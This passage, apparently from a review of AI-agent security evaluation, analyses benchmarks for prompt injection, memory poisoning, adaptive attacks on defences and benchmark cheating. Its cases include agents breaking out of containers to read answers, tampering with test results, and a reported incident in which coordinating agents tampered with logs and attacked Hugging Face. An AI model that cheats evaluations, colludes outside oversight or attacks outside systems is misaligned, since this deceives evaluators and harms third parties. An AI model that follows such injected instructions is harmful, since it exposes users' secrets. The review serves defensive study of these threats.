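The last column is calculated from Rashidi's counts. From depth 1 to depth 2, the attack success rate falls by two thirds, but the rate among runs that reached the injection falls only from 67% to 57%. Most of the apparent improvement comes from agents that finished before reaching the injection. The zeros at depths 4 and 5 are little evidence of security, since the tasks needed only three calls.

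Only seven runs reached the injection at each of depths 2 and 3, so even the fall to 29% could be chance. The 95% interval for the 60% figure at depth 1 is 39% to 78%. The number of calls is also an imperfect measure of what an agent has read, because in one scenario the agent called the poisoned third tool first.

Rashidi notes that 12 of the 18 successes (67%) occurred at depth 1 and suggests that cleaning only the first tool result would prevent that share of attacks. This would be true only if attackers spread their injections evenly across positions and didn't move them in response to the defence.

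AgentS4D separates exposure from resistance in its scoring. Besides the ordinary ASR, Zhou and colleagues calculate a conditional rate:

conditional ASR = unsafe runs / (unsafe runs + explicit defences + safe runs with confirmed contact)

This leaves out about 670 runs in which the agent stayed safe without any sign that it had encountered the planted content, or in which the records were too poor to judge. Leaving them out raises the overall rate from 68.0% to 75.8%. The ordinary rate is the better guide to likelihood if the agent in use would miss the attack as often as it did in the test, but the conditional rate is better if the attacker can put the content where the agent is sure to look, such as the first email in the inbox.

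### Channels outside the test

An attack success rate covers only the routes the benchmark uses to deliver attacks. AgentS4D uses six: the user's message, an uploaded file, a web page, an add-on skill, stored memory and an outside tool service. It also labels each attack by strategy, such as impersonating an authority or hiding the instruction in encoded text.

The same attack strategy succeeded at very different rates depending on the route. Covert embedding had a conditional ASR of 98.66% through skills and 46.53% through tool services. For encoded text, the rates were 93.97% through skills and 40.59% through tool services. Testing these strategies only through tool services would have produced less than half the rate found with skills. InjecAgent and AgentDojo deliver all their attacks through tool results.

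It is harder to say how much of this difference is due to the channel, because the skill attacks and tool attacks were not matched and appeared in different tasks with different harms. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared 66 cases in 32 groups. Within each group, the task, strategy and intended harm were the same, and only the channel and its accompanying details changed. For the same agent, the ASR differed between channels by an average of 40.6 percentage points.

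That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Almost every group has just two cases, and each agent ran each case once, so the difference within a group is nearly always 0 or 100 percentage points. If every run had a 68% chance of being unsafe, whatever the channel, the two runs in a pair would differ about 44% of the time (2 × 0.68 × 0.32). Chance alone could therefore produce an average gap of this size, and each case would have to be run repeatedly to tell whether the channel has a real effect.

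AgentCanary and DTap also found that attacks work better through skills than through the content an agent reads. All three benchmarks give the attacker more control over a skill than over a web page. In AgentS4D, the attacker writes the whole package, including its instructions and any scripts, and the agent is given that package to use. Owners who install outside skills on their agents can't infer much about how dangerous those skills are from a low ASR on emails and web pages.

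### Harm that outlasts the session

Most tests end when the agent finishes one task. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorted 116 papers by the part of the agent they concern and by how long an attack takes to work. It found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions, lie dormant in a model's weights, or have no single triggering input.

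Chu's claim depends on what counts as a benchmark. Li and colleagues list seven benchmarks that mainly concern memory or stored state, including MINJA, in which ordinary user queries plant false records in an agent's memory. Chu discusses MINJA as an attack that crosses sessions, not as a benchmark. Chu also did all the classification alone and did not measure whether a second person would agree. Even so, Li and colleagues separately reach a similar conclusion, that none of their 40 benchmarks systematically measures how an agent's safety changes over extended use.

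AgentCanary has since tested attacks that act in a later session, and *Bad Memory* looks at what happens to the planted instruction itself. Its researchers built a workspace for a fictional software engineer, with files of preferences and project notes that the agent loads or consults in each session. They planted one of three instructions there:

- expose the user's private login key in new code;
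- install the outdated library;
- recommend a particular credit card in answer to any question about money.

The agent then worked through three sessions. The first and last contained an ordinary task that could trigger the planted instruction, and the middle one contained an unrelated task during which the agent might tidy its files. The researchers repeated each sequence ten times and recorded the ASR in the first and last sessions. They also recorded the persistence rate, which is the share of sequences in which the instruction remained at the end.

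| Model and planted instruction | ASR, first session | ASR, last session | Instruction still present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, login key | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, outdated library | 80% | 10% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, credit card | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, login key | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, outdated library | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, credit card | 0% | 0% | 90% |
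| GPT-5.2, login key | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, outdated library | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, credit card | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5, login key | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| GPT-5.5, outdated library | 80% | 10% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5, credit card | 100% | 90% | 100% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 became more vulnerable to the login-key attack over the sessions. In the first session, it often wrote the key-reading code into a project file. By the last, that file looked like an established example, and the model copied the code every time.

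With the outdated library, the attack success rate for Haiku and GPT-5.5 fell from 80% to 10% by the last session. It fell because the models had already installed the flawed library two sessions earlier and didn't need to install it again, not because they had become more careful. The low final rate doesn't reflect the damage the attack had already done.

Claude Opus 4.7 never exposed the key or recommended the card, but it almost always left the instruction in place. With the credit card rule, it warned the user and offered to delete the lines, while Haiku and GPT-5.2 sometimes deleted them without asking. Opus's caution about changing the user's files creates a risk that a weaker model could follow the instruction if it opens the workspace next, for example when the user reaches a usage limit and switches to a cheaper model. A test of Opus alone would give an ASR of zero despite this risk.

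*Bad Memory* starts after the attacker has already altered the files, so it doesn't measure the risk of the whole attack. It reports that in early trials it was not easy to make an agent write hostile content from outside into its own memory. If an outsider managed this in 2% of attempts and the planted instruction later worked 80% of the time, the full attack would succeed in 1.6% of attempts. But one success could affect every later session, so it would do more harm than a success in a test that ends after one task. The results are also imprecise because each comes from ten trials. An attack with a true success rate of 20% would fail all ten about 11% of the time.

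### Tasks that need nothing from the environment

A benchmark's ordinary tasks, as well as its attacks, can make an agent, and especially a defence, look better than it is. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 78 papers on attacks and defences, found that most benchmarks use tasks whose steps are fully specified in the user's request. Real users also give agents what the review calls context-dependent tasks, in which the agent must decide what to do based on what it finds along the way.

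"Pay the December bill" is close to the first kind, since the agent knows from the start that it must open a file and make one payment. "Check the supplier's email and do whatever they need to release the order" is the second kind, because the agent can't plan its actions until it has read the email, which is where an attacker would put instructions.

Suppose a defence prevents anything in an email from influencing which tool the agent calls. It blocks the attacker's extra payment on the first task without affecting the user's task, but on the second it blocks both the attack and the user's task. If a benchmark contains only tasks of the first kind, the defence gets a low attack success rate and high utility, and a company discovers only after deploying it that it also blocks legitimate tasks.

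Wang and colleagues built AgentPI, a benchmark with five types of context-dependent task and matching attacks, and tested eight defences on it. No defence combined high trustworthiness, high utility and low delay. Some defences that restrict the agent's actions cost up to three times as much to run as the undefended agent, while others refused so early that the agent was unusable for complex tasks. Defences that filter or rewrite text were cheaper but failed against more sophisticated attacks.

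A defence of this kind does lower the attack success rate, but it also leaves the agent able to do less. In a survey of 247 papers on agent security, Ling and colleagues found that evaluations often underreport cost, delay and what happens when the system has to fall back on something else. According to Li and colleagues, 24 of their 40 benchmarks report safety but not whether the agent still does its job.

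### How far one benchmark's score carries

INFUSE shows how much an ASR depends on choices other than the model. Nguyen and colleagues tested defences on a subset of 20 attacks and up to ten tasks, chosen because agents were most vulnerable there. Across the five models in that experiment, the ASR without a defence was 58.2%, compared with 19.6% for the whole benchmark. Explicit instructions to ignore embedded commands cut the subset's ASR to 14.3%. That is a reduction of about three quarters, but comparing 14.3% with the benchmark's average of 19.6% would make it look much smaller.

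The measured success rate also depends on the judge. INFUSE's main score comes from GPT-4o-mini, which agreed only moderately with human reviewers (κ = 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce) and tended to miss successful attacks. A panel of three models from different companies agreed with the reviewers much more closely (κ = 0.92). INFUSE's average attack success rate of 19.6% is therefore probably too low.

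Nguyen and colleagues ran their main tests in Mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness that gives the model little more than a command line. To check whether their results held in other software, they took attacks that had succeeded there and repeated them in Claude Code and Codex CLI, two commercial coding agents, with the same model and task. Only 102 of 456 (22.4%) succeeded again.

The replay does not show that the commercial products remove 78% of the risk, because it included only attacks that had already worked once in Mini-SWE-agent. Agents vary from run to run, so some of those attacks would have failed on a second try there too. The replay also left out attacks that had failed in Mini-SWE-agent but might have worked in Claude Code. The comparison does show that an attack success rate from one harness cannot be used as an estimate for another.

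### Do benchmarks rank agents alike?

A buyer choosing between two models needs to know only which is safer, but model rankings may not carry over from one benchmark to another any better than the percentages do. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four benchmarks: AgentDojo and InjecAgent for injection, AgentHarm for harmful requests from the user, and ODCV-Bench for agents that break rules to meet a performance target. They used Kendall's W to measure agreement between the rankings, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. W was 0.10 (*p* = 0.94), so random rankings would agree at least as well about 94% of the time.

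Li and colleagues conclude that the choice of benchmark can lead to contradictory judgements about safety. Their data support this less well for security, for two reasons. First, the benchmarks measure different things, and there is no obvious reason to expect a model that refuses harmful requests to resist injected ones too. Second, only AgentDojo and InjecAgent test injection, and 10 of the 12 models scored 0% on InjecAgent, which leaves almost no ranking to compare.

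The AgentDojo results also look odd. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all have an attack success rate of 100% on 250 cases, though none of InjecAgent's 50 attacks worked on any of them. Grok 4.20, the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench, is the safest on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues consider the 100% scores genuine, arguing that highly capable agents follow every instruction. They also point out that most of AgentDojo's environments rank the models consistently.

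The disagreement may instead come from an error in the AgentDojo column. The paper calculated ASR as one minus AgentDojo's "security" value. If that value already counted successful attacks, the subtraction reversed the ranking, and the environments would agree more than they appear to. The published paper does not settle this. W, recalculated from the rounded scores of the 11 models with complete results and corrected for ties, is about 0.19 with the AgentDojo column as printed and about 0.56 with it reversed. The claim that benchmarks contradict each other therefore depends heavily on one column that needs checking.

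Model rankings within a single benchmark seem steadier when only the harness changes. In AgentS4D, Qwen3.7-Plus had the lowest conditional attack success rate of the five models in all four harnesses, between 58.0% and 63.9%. But the harness with the lowest rate varied by model. It was OpenClaw for three models and Hermes for the other two.

INFUSE suggests the same conclusion, although Nguyen and colleagues emphasise that rankings need not persist. Their replay rates cover only attacks that had already succeeded, so multiplying each rate by the model's original attack success rate on the same set of attacks gives a fairer comparison. The product is a rough estimate of how often an attack works in both harnesses.

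| Second harness and model | ASR in Mini-SWE-agent | Share that succeeded again | Estimated success in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.5% | 28.0% | 2.7% |
| Claude Code, GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% | 18.9% | 8.8% |
| Claude Code, Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 53.0% | 35.7% | 18.9% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5 Nano | 11.6% | 9.3% | 1.1% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4 | 15.0% | 16.0% | 2.4% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% | 21.2% | 9.9% |

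Each group keeps its original order under this estimate. The evidence is limited, with only 25 replayed attacks for Claude Haiku 4.5. It still omits attacks that work only in the second harness.

### What a narrow test can still do

Defenders of these benchmarks can reply that a test can be useful without predicting losses. A developer who runs the same attacks on every new version will notice if an attack that used to fail begins to succeed. Ling and colleagues recommend this use, comparing many current evaluations to one-off exercises and proposing suites that replay old injections, malicious tool results and poisoned memories each time the prompts, tools or policies change. They consider AgentDojo a useful starting point but think it would need to be connected to the checks that software teams run before a release.

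A narrow test works well for comparing versions of an agent because the tasks, attacks, harness and success check stay the same. If the attack success rate rises from 2% to 15%, the developer has found a problem in the new version, however often real attacks occur. A benchmark that current models have mastered is still somewhat useful for this. InjecAgent's 0% scores can't show which of ten models is best, but a rise to 10% in a new version would be a clear warning.

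A fall in the ASR is harder to interpret than a rise. The new version may resist the attacks, or it may read fewer files, run out of budget sooner or have learned those particular attacks. Comparing different models is hard for the same reasons, and because their tests may have differed. In INFUSE, the number of attacked runs without a defence ranged from 94 for one model to 1,977 for another, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best score in the table because a spending limit cut its runs short.

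## Do scores hold when attackers and tested agents adapt?

Scores from a fixed list of attacks usually don't hold once attackers can study a defence and respond to it. When researchers designed new attacks against 12 published defences, most of the attacks succeeded over 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. The tested agent can adapt too. If it finds exploiting the benchmark easier than doing the task, its score no longer measures what the designers intended.

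### Why a fixed list gives only a lower bound

A fixed list is a set of attacks that researchers write before the test and run unchanged on every agent. An adaptive attacker knows the defence, or can probe it, and changes the attack in response.

Suppose a benchmark tests the bill-paying agent with a fixed list of three wordings of the false bank details, which succeed 2%, 5% and 20% of the time. The benchmark reports the average, 9%. An attacker who could test all three would then use only the third and succeed 20% of the time, and one who kept rewriting it might do better.

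More generally, let *p*(*a*) be the chance that attack *a* succeeds against a particular agent, and let *A* be the set of all attacks that the threat model allows. For a list of *n* attacks from *A*:

ASR = (1/n) Σ p(aᵢ) ≤ the highest p(aᵢ) on the list ≤ the highest p(a) in A

The average can't exceed the success rate of the best attack on the list, which can't exceed that of the best attack in *A*. Apart from sampling error, the measured ASR is therefore a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, but only if the real attacker could carry out every attack on the list. A list that includes rewriting a whole bill could overstate the risk from someone who can add only one line.

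The gap is likely to be wide when a defence's designers have already seen the list of attacks, because they can adjust the defence until those attacks fail. In real use, the developer releases the product first and the attacker then responds to it.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against attackers who could adapt to them. Some of these defences target prompt injections and others target jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get a model to break its developer's rules.

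The automated attacks all run in a loop in which a program proposes attacks, scores how close each one came to succeeding, and uses the best to produce the next set. In one version, a language model rewrites the most promising attacks. In another, reinforcement learning trains the attacking model. For each defence, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to work.

| Type of defence | Defence | Result of the adaptive attack |
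|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | ASR above 95% for both |
| | RPO | ASR of 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | ASR of 100% |
| | StruQ | Succeeded in every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | ASR of 96% |
| Separate model that filters text | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | ASR above 90% for each |
| | PIGuard | ASR of 71% |
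| Check that relies on a secret | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
| | MELON | ASR of 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Against AgentDojo's fixed attacks, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching kept the attack success rate as low as 1%, and MetaSecAlign's reported rate was 2%. MetaSecAlign also did well in the *SecOPD* comparison of training methods, which used a different model. That result would not hold if an adaptive attacker could raise MetaSecAlign's attack success rate to 96% there too.

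More than 500 people also attacked the defences in an online competition. They found 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON. On a selected set of cases, the fixed attack never succeeded, the automated search succeeded in 69%, and the human participants collectively succeeded in all. A case counted as broken if any participant broke it, so the human result does not show that a typical participant outperformed the automated search. But a defence in use also faces many attackers, and one success may be enough to cause harm.

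Nasr and colleagues warn against using their figures to rank the defences, because they followed each defence's original test procedure, and these differed. The attackers also had different amounts of information. In the tests of filters, for example, the attacking program received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which an outsider sending a poisoned email would not normally see.

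### A simple filter that beats the benchmarks

If fixed attacks are weak, a very simple defence should stop them. *Indirect Prompt Injections* presents one that places a second language model, the Sanitizer, between the agent and its tools. The Sanitizer receives the user's request and each tool result, then rewrites the result to leave out anything that looks like an injected instruction. The agent sees only the rewritten version. The Sanitizer used the same prompt for every benchmark and had no extra training.

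| Benchmark, with GPT-4o as the agent | ASR without defence | ASR with Sanitizer |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 57.7% | 0% |
| τ-bench, with attacks added | 56.1% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, basic attacks | 8.3% | 0.3% |
| Agent Security Bench (ASB) | 68.8% | 16.3% |

The paper's abstract claims perfect security on all four benchmarks, but the ASB result contradicts this. The researchers attribute the remaining 16.3% to ASB's success check, which counts any use of an attacker's tool, even a harmless one, as a successful attack.

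ASB also adds the attacker's tools to the agent's shortlist, whether or not the agent chose them. When an undefended agent chose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.3%, so most of the original successes depended on ASB adding those tools. This doesn't contradict the lower-bound argument, because ASB gave the attacker a power that the threat model did not include.

The researchers then attacked the Sanitizer in three stages on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, moving to the next stage only when the previous one failed. They also tested PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and delete injections. Its previously reported attack success rate on AgentDojo was 0.47%.

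| Cumulative ASR | PromptArmor | Sanitizer |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's existing attack | 8.0% | 0% |
| Plus seven more deceptive templates | 72.0% | 12.5% |
| Plus an attacker that knows the defence and revises for ten rounds | 75.5% | 30.0% |

PromptArmor failed mostly at the second stage, before the attacker had adapted to it, so a better fixed list of attacks would have exposed most of its weakness. The Sanitizer did much better, but its failure rate still rose from zero to 30%. The researchers call it strongly robust, which is generous, especially since their attacker had only ten rounds and 30% is a lower bound.

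They concluded that researchers should stop using InjecAgent and ASB in future security evaluations and instead use a repaired version of AgentDojo with stronger, adaptive attacks. They also recommended the Sanitizer as a baseline. If a more complicated defence only matches the Sanitizer on the old attacks, those results don't justify its extra complexity.

### A public competition against 13 models

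*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models for a share of $40,000. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents with ordinary tools, 15 involved coding agents, and 8 involved agents that operate a computer through its screen.

Each scenario stopped a conversation partway and left a gap in an email, file or web page for the participant to fill. The agent then took one turn, which could include several rounds of tool calls. In most scenarios, the attack had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final message. A program usually checked the action, and a language model judged the message. The organisers hid the models' names so that reputation would not affect which models participants attacked.

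Requiring attackers to conceal the attack lowers the reported rates. About 16% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro caused the harmful action, but only about 53% of those also passed the check on the final message, so the attack success rate was 8.5%.

Participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The number of attempts per success in this table is calculated from the ASR.

| Model | ASR | Average attempts per success |
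|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 200 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 77 |
| Kimi K2 | 4.8% | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 12 |

Participants succeeded in only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, but they broke it at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios included in the final results (35%). They broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. An ASR from a fixed benchmark is usually a per-attempt rate, like the 0.5%, while tests in which an attacker keeps searching until something works produce a rate more like the 35%. This difference may explain part of the jump from 1% to over 95% in the tests by Nasr and colleagues.

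Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability because participants had more information than most real attackers. They could see the conversation and knew exactly which tool call to aim for. But the rates are not an upper bound on what a more persistent attacker could do with the same information. For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign of levelling off, so a longer competition would probably have broken more scenarios.

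The competition also shows that a model's score on a fixed list of attacks depends on which model the attacks were collected from. The researchers ran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A list built by attacking a weak model can therefore make a strong one look almost perfectly secure, even when other attacks would break it.

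To limit misuse, the organisers published only 95 attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen and failed on every closed model. As with b3, the public attacks are much weaker than those used for the published results. The organisers offer to run the full set for researchers.

### How much effort should the attacker get?

Developers can object that adaptive tests assume an unrealistic attacker. Someone who sends a poisoned bill may not know which defence the agent uses, can't see a filter's confidence scores, and may get caught after a few failures. Many real attackers will just reuse a message that has worked elsewhere. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, saying filters can still block unsophisticated attacks.

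They nonetheless did not limit the attacker's computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows the system's design and has plenty of resources. Some defences, such as encryption, remain secure under this assumption because breaking them would take more computation than anyone has. A defence that a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break in a day lacks that protection.

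An attacker may also be able to practise without the victim noticing. If the agent is a commercial product, the attacker can buy a copy, try thousands of messages on it and send the victim only the one that works. Attackers can also reuse an attack on many targets, which reduces the effort needed for each one. In the public competition, one template with small changes worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

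A single ASR from a fixed list of attacks covers only an attacker who makes no effort to adapt. Testers can cover the range between that attacker and an unlimited one by stating the attacker's budget and varying it. The three-stage test of the Sanitizer roughly does this, and the ASR rose from 0% to 12.5% to 30% as the attacker's effort increased. A developer worried mainly about careless mass attacks can look at the low-budget result, while a bank can look at the high-budget one. The MELON tests vary the attacker's knowledge instead, and keeping the design secret reduced the ASR only from 95% to 76%.

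### Tests that go out of date

Even a strong list of attacks becomes a less demanding test over time, because developers train new models to resist known attacks and attackers find new attacks. For this reason, Dziemian and colleagues planned to repeat their competition with new scenarios and models. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model from the developer Reflection, the competition ran in late 2025 and five more times by August 2026. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier contest on the same platform, held in March and April 2025, with 22 models and both direct and indirect attacks.

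In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks of an agent's own security skills go out of date in a similar way. They base the argument on an imaginary benchmark, BrokenBench, rather than an experiment. The agent receives C programs inside containers, and each program has a known vulnerability. It has to identify the type of flaw, find the affected function and write a working exploit. The answers are stored on the host computer, outside the containers.

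BrokenBench, released in 2024, uses flaws from real open-source projects. By 2026, developers had fixed most of these flaws and published detailed explanations. A model trained on those explanations scores higher by remembering the answers, not by getting better at finding new flaws. The benchmark also lacks the types of flaw that have become common since 2024. Security researchers have used outdated data before, testing intrusion detectors for over a decade on datasets from the early 1990s that became obsolete within two years.

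Keeping a benchmark's exact questions secret may not be enough, because developers can also train a model on the benchmark's format and typical environment. Abdelnabi and colleagues call this "bench-maxxing" and hypothesise that it raises scores even if the model has never seen the questions.

One proposal is to treat a benchmark like a consumer price index, which measures inflation using a basket of goods that statisticians update as people's spending changes. Benchmark designers would regularly replace old tasks with new ones. A score of 60% this year may then not mean the same as 60% last year, so the proposal also includes a stable set of tasks for comparison over time.

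*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can find and repair new vulnerabilities inserted into real open-source software. To try to prevent memorisation, the researchers published 100 tasks and kept 150 private. The agents had no internet access, and the success check rejected known fixes for the original software's flaws.

Across 11 agents, scores on the public and private tasks differed by an average of 2.7 percentage points. Six agents did better on the public tasks and five on the private ones. One would expect roughly this result from a new benchmark whose answers no model has seen, so it doesn't show how well the private set prevents memorisation. If future models improve much more on the public tasks than on the private ones, they have probably learned the published answers.

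### The same agent on another day

An agent can also get different results on the same task even when the task and model stay the same. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues gave every agent four attempts at each of their 250 tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded all four times on 138 tasks and on only some attempts on 44. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded all four times on 132 and on only some attempts on 66. The two agents' average scores were close, at 64.2% and 67.1%, but Claude Opus 5.5 was less consistent and gained more from extra attempts.

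An agent that usually writes safe code may occasionally write something dangerous, so for security the worst run can matter more than the average. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend repeating each task and reporting how much the results vary, the worst result and how often serious failures occur.

An agent can also get credit for an error it introduced. In another BrokenBench example, the agent writes a testing program that contains a memory error. When the program crashes, the agent reports a flaw in the software it was supposed to examine. BrokenBench checks only for a crash, so it counts the report as a success.

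### When the agent attacks the test

The agent in that example raises its score by accident, but a skilled agent can also do so by attacking the benchmark. In the main BrokenBench example, the agent notices that its container can reach the software that manages all the containers. It uses that access to start a new container with more privileges, reads the answers from the host and submits them without examining any of the programs.

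An agent that breaks out of a container to find the answers to a hacking test has shown real hacking skill, though not the skill the test was supposed to measure. In most benchmarks, cheating and ability are easy to distinguish in principle, since a model that copies the answers to a maths test, for example, has not shown that it can do maths. Abdelnabi and colleagues conclude that the test environment has to be more secure than the software the agent is supposed to attack, because otherwise attacking the environment is the easier way to get a high score.

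They distinguish two kinds of protection:

- Inner protections are limits on what the agent is inclined to do, such as training it not to cheat.
- Outer protections are limits on what it can do, such as keeping the answers on a separate machine that the agent can't reach.

Most benchmarks rely on inner protections, which is risky when the test rewards the agent for thinking like an attacker. Outer protections can fail too, so the article also recommends canaries, which are hidden random values placed where an honest agent would have no reason to look. If a canary appears in the agent's answer, the agent has reached something it shouldn't have, and the testers should discard the score. A canary can't catch an agent that reads the secret files but doesn't repeat the value.

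Another proposal is to test the benchmark itself against an attacker with a stated budget before using it. If an agent instructed to cheat can't do so with, say, $10,000 of computing, and honest agents can complete the tasks for less, a high score is more likely to reflect real ability.

### An audit of ten benchmarks

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026; not the Wang and colleagues who built AgentPI) built BenchJack for this kind of audit in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* BenchJack uses a coding agent to read a benchmark's code, look for eight types of flaw and build an exploit that gets the highest possible score without doing the tasks. The exploit must run through the benchmark's normal procedure and use only information and actions available to a tested model.

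BenchJack audited ten popular benchmarks for coding, web browsing and other computer work. It found 219 flaws and got near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving any tasks. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, for example, the tests run in the same container as the agent's submitted code. The agent can submit a short file that changes every test result to a pass, and the benchmark accepts the changed results.

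These exploits show that cheating is possible, but not that it produced the published scores. Some cases of cheating are documented, however. The audit cites IQuest-Coder-V1, a model with a reported score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, which got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from the software's history.

None of the ten audited benchmarks tests prompt injection, so the audit doesn't show how many prompt injection benchmarks have similar flaws. At least one, ASB, does. Its utility check depends only on which tools the agent called, and some models got a perfect score by calling every available tool.

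When the researchers patched the ten benchmarks, the original exploits almost stopped working. But when they ran BenchJack again on the patched versions, only four of the patches had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. Rerunning BenchJack is like testing a defence against an adaptive attacker instead of a fixed list of attacks.

Three rounds of patching and attacking brought the share below 10% on four better-designed benchmarks, and to zero on two of them. A zero means only that BenchJack found no further exploit, so some may remain. Wang and colleagues say patches are not enough for the benchmarks outside those four, because the agent and the scoring program share an environment that the designers would have to rebuild.

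### Finding out whether an agent cheated

A flawed benchmark can still produce a valid score if the agent doesn't use the flaw. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which agents had to match telecom records belonging to the same customer. One agent did the work using the files provided, while another found the hidden answers online and copied them. Both got full marks, and nobody could tell from the final files alone which agent had cheated.

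Researchers found cheating in 314 (69%) of 456 runs from three benchmarks. That figure doesn't estimate how often agents cheat, because the researchers selected the 456 from more than 31,000 runs, and some came from agents that testers had encouraged to cheat. Agents usually did some legitimate work before trying to cheat, and the median first attempt came 60% of the way through the run, so a check only at the start or the end could miss it.

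BenchShield records what happens outside the agent's control, including which files reach the scoring program and where the final score comes from. In a test on 144 runs, it gave no verdict on 18 and was right on 121 of the other 126 (96%). It cleared no run with deliberate cheating, but wrongly flagged three honest runs. A language model given only the agent's own record of its actions was right 36% of the time.

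Zheng and colleagues also estimated that moving the scoring program to a separate environment would prevent cheating on 82% to 95% of the vulnerable tasks for each of four types of flaw, including exposed answers and score tampering. It would not help with two other types: scoring programs that award a pass when something goes wrong, and checks that accept work that doesn't meet the task's goal. In one mathematics task, the scoring program ran separately, but the agent's submission contained a setting that turned off part of the proof checker, so the scoring program accepted a false proof and gave it full marks.

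### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

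About 1,200 agents were supposed to work alone in separate sandboxes, but they communicated through a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, wrote in a summary of the report that within four hours the agents had developed a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task. They then spent several days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheats, including by tampering with logs. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a secondary account, reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

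METR's investigators concluded that the agents seemed to be acting mainly to learn how ExploitGym's scoring program worked. That conclusion is tentative because it depends partly on the agents' own records, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed.

ExploitGym specified what the agents were supposed to attack, but its effective threat model did not treat the agents themselves as adversaries who might attack the scoring program, the sandbox or an outside company. Besides making the score unreliable, this omission left Hugging Face exposed to attack, although it was not part of the test and had not agreed to be a target.

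## What would it mean for a defence to relocate risk?

A defence relocates risk if it lowers the expected loss at the point it protects and, as a result, raises the expected loss somewhere else. Both changes are relative to what would have happened without the defence. A successful attack on an unprotected channel is not enough to show relocation, because the same attack might have worked without the defence.

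### Expected loss across channels

Adding up the expected losses (*N* × *p* × *L*) across channels and dividing by the total number of attempts gives the expected loss per attempt:

R = Σ over channels (s × p × L)

Here *s* is the share of attempts that come through a channel, and *p* and *L* are still the success rate and the average loss. The total expected loss is *R* times the total number of attempts.

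The loss *L* depends largely on what the agent has permission to do. For example, *MATRA* (2026), which sets out a method for rating the risks of agent systems, lowers one rating from 6 (high) to 3 (moderate) when the agent can read a database but not change it.

Suppose attackers can reach an agent through its email or its memory, and each successful attack causes the user one unit of harm. A new defence cuts the success rate of email attacks from 40% to 4%. The table shows three things that could happen next.

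| | Loss through email (*s* × *p*) | Loss through memory (*s* × *p*) | *R* | Fall in *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80% × 40% = 0.320 | 20% × 20% = 0.040 | 0.360 | |
| Defence, attackers stay where they are | 80% × 4% = 0.032 | 20% × 20% = 0.040 | 0.072 | 80% |
| Defence, memory now gets 90% of attempts | 10% × 4% = 0.004 | 90% × 20% = 0.180 | 0.184 | 49% |
| Same, and memory's success rate rises to 35% | 10% × 4% = 0.004 | 90% × 35% = 0.315 | 0.319 | 11% |

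A benchmark that tests only email would give the same result in all three cases, a fall in ASR from 40% to 4%.

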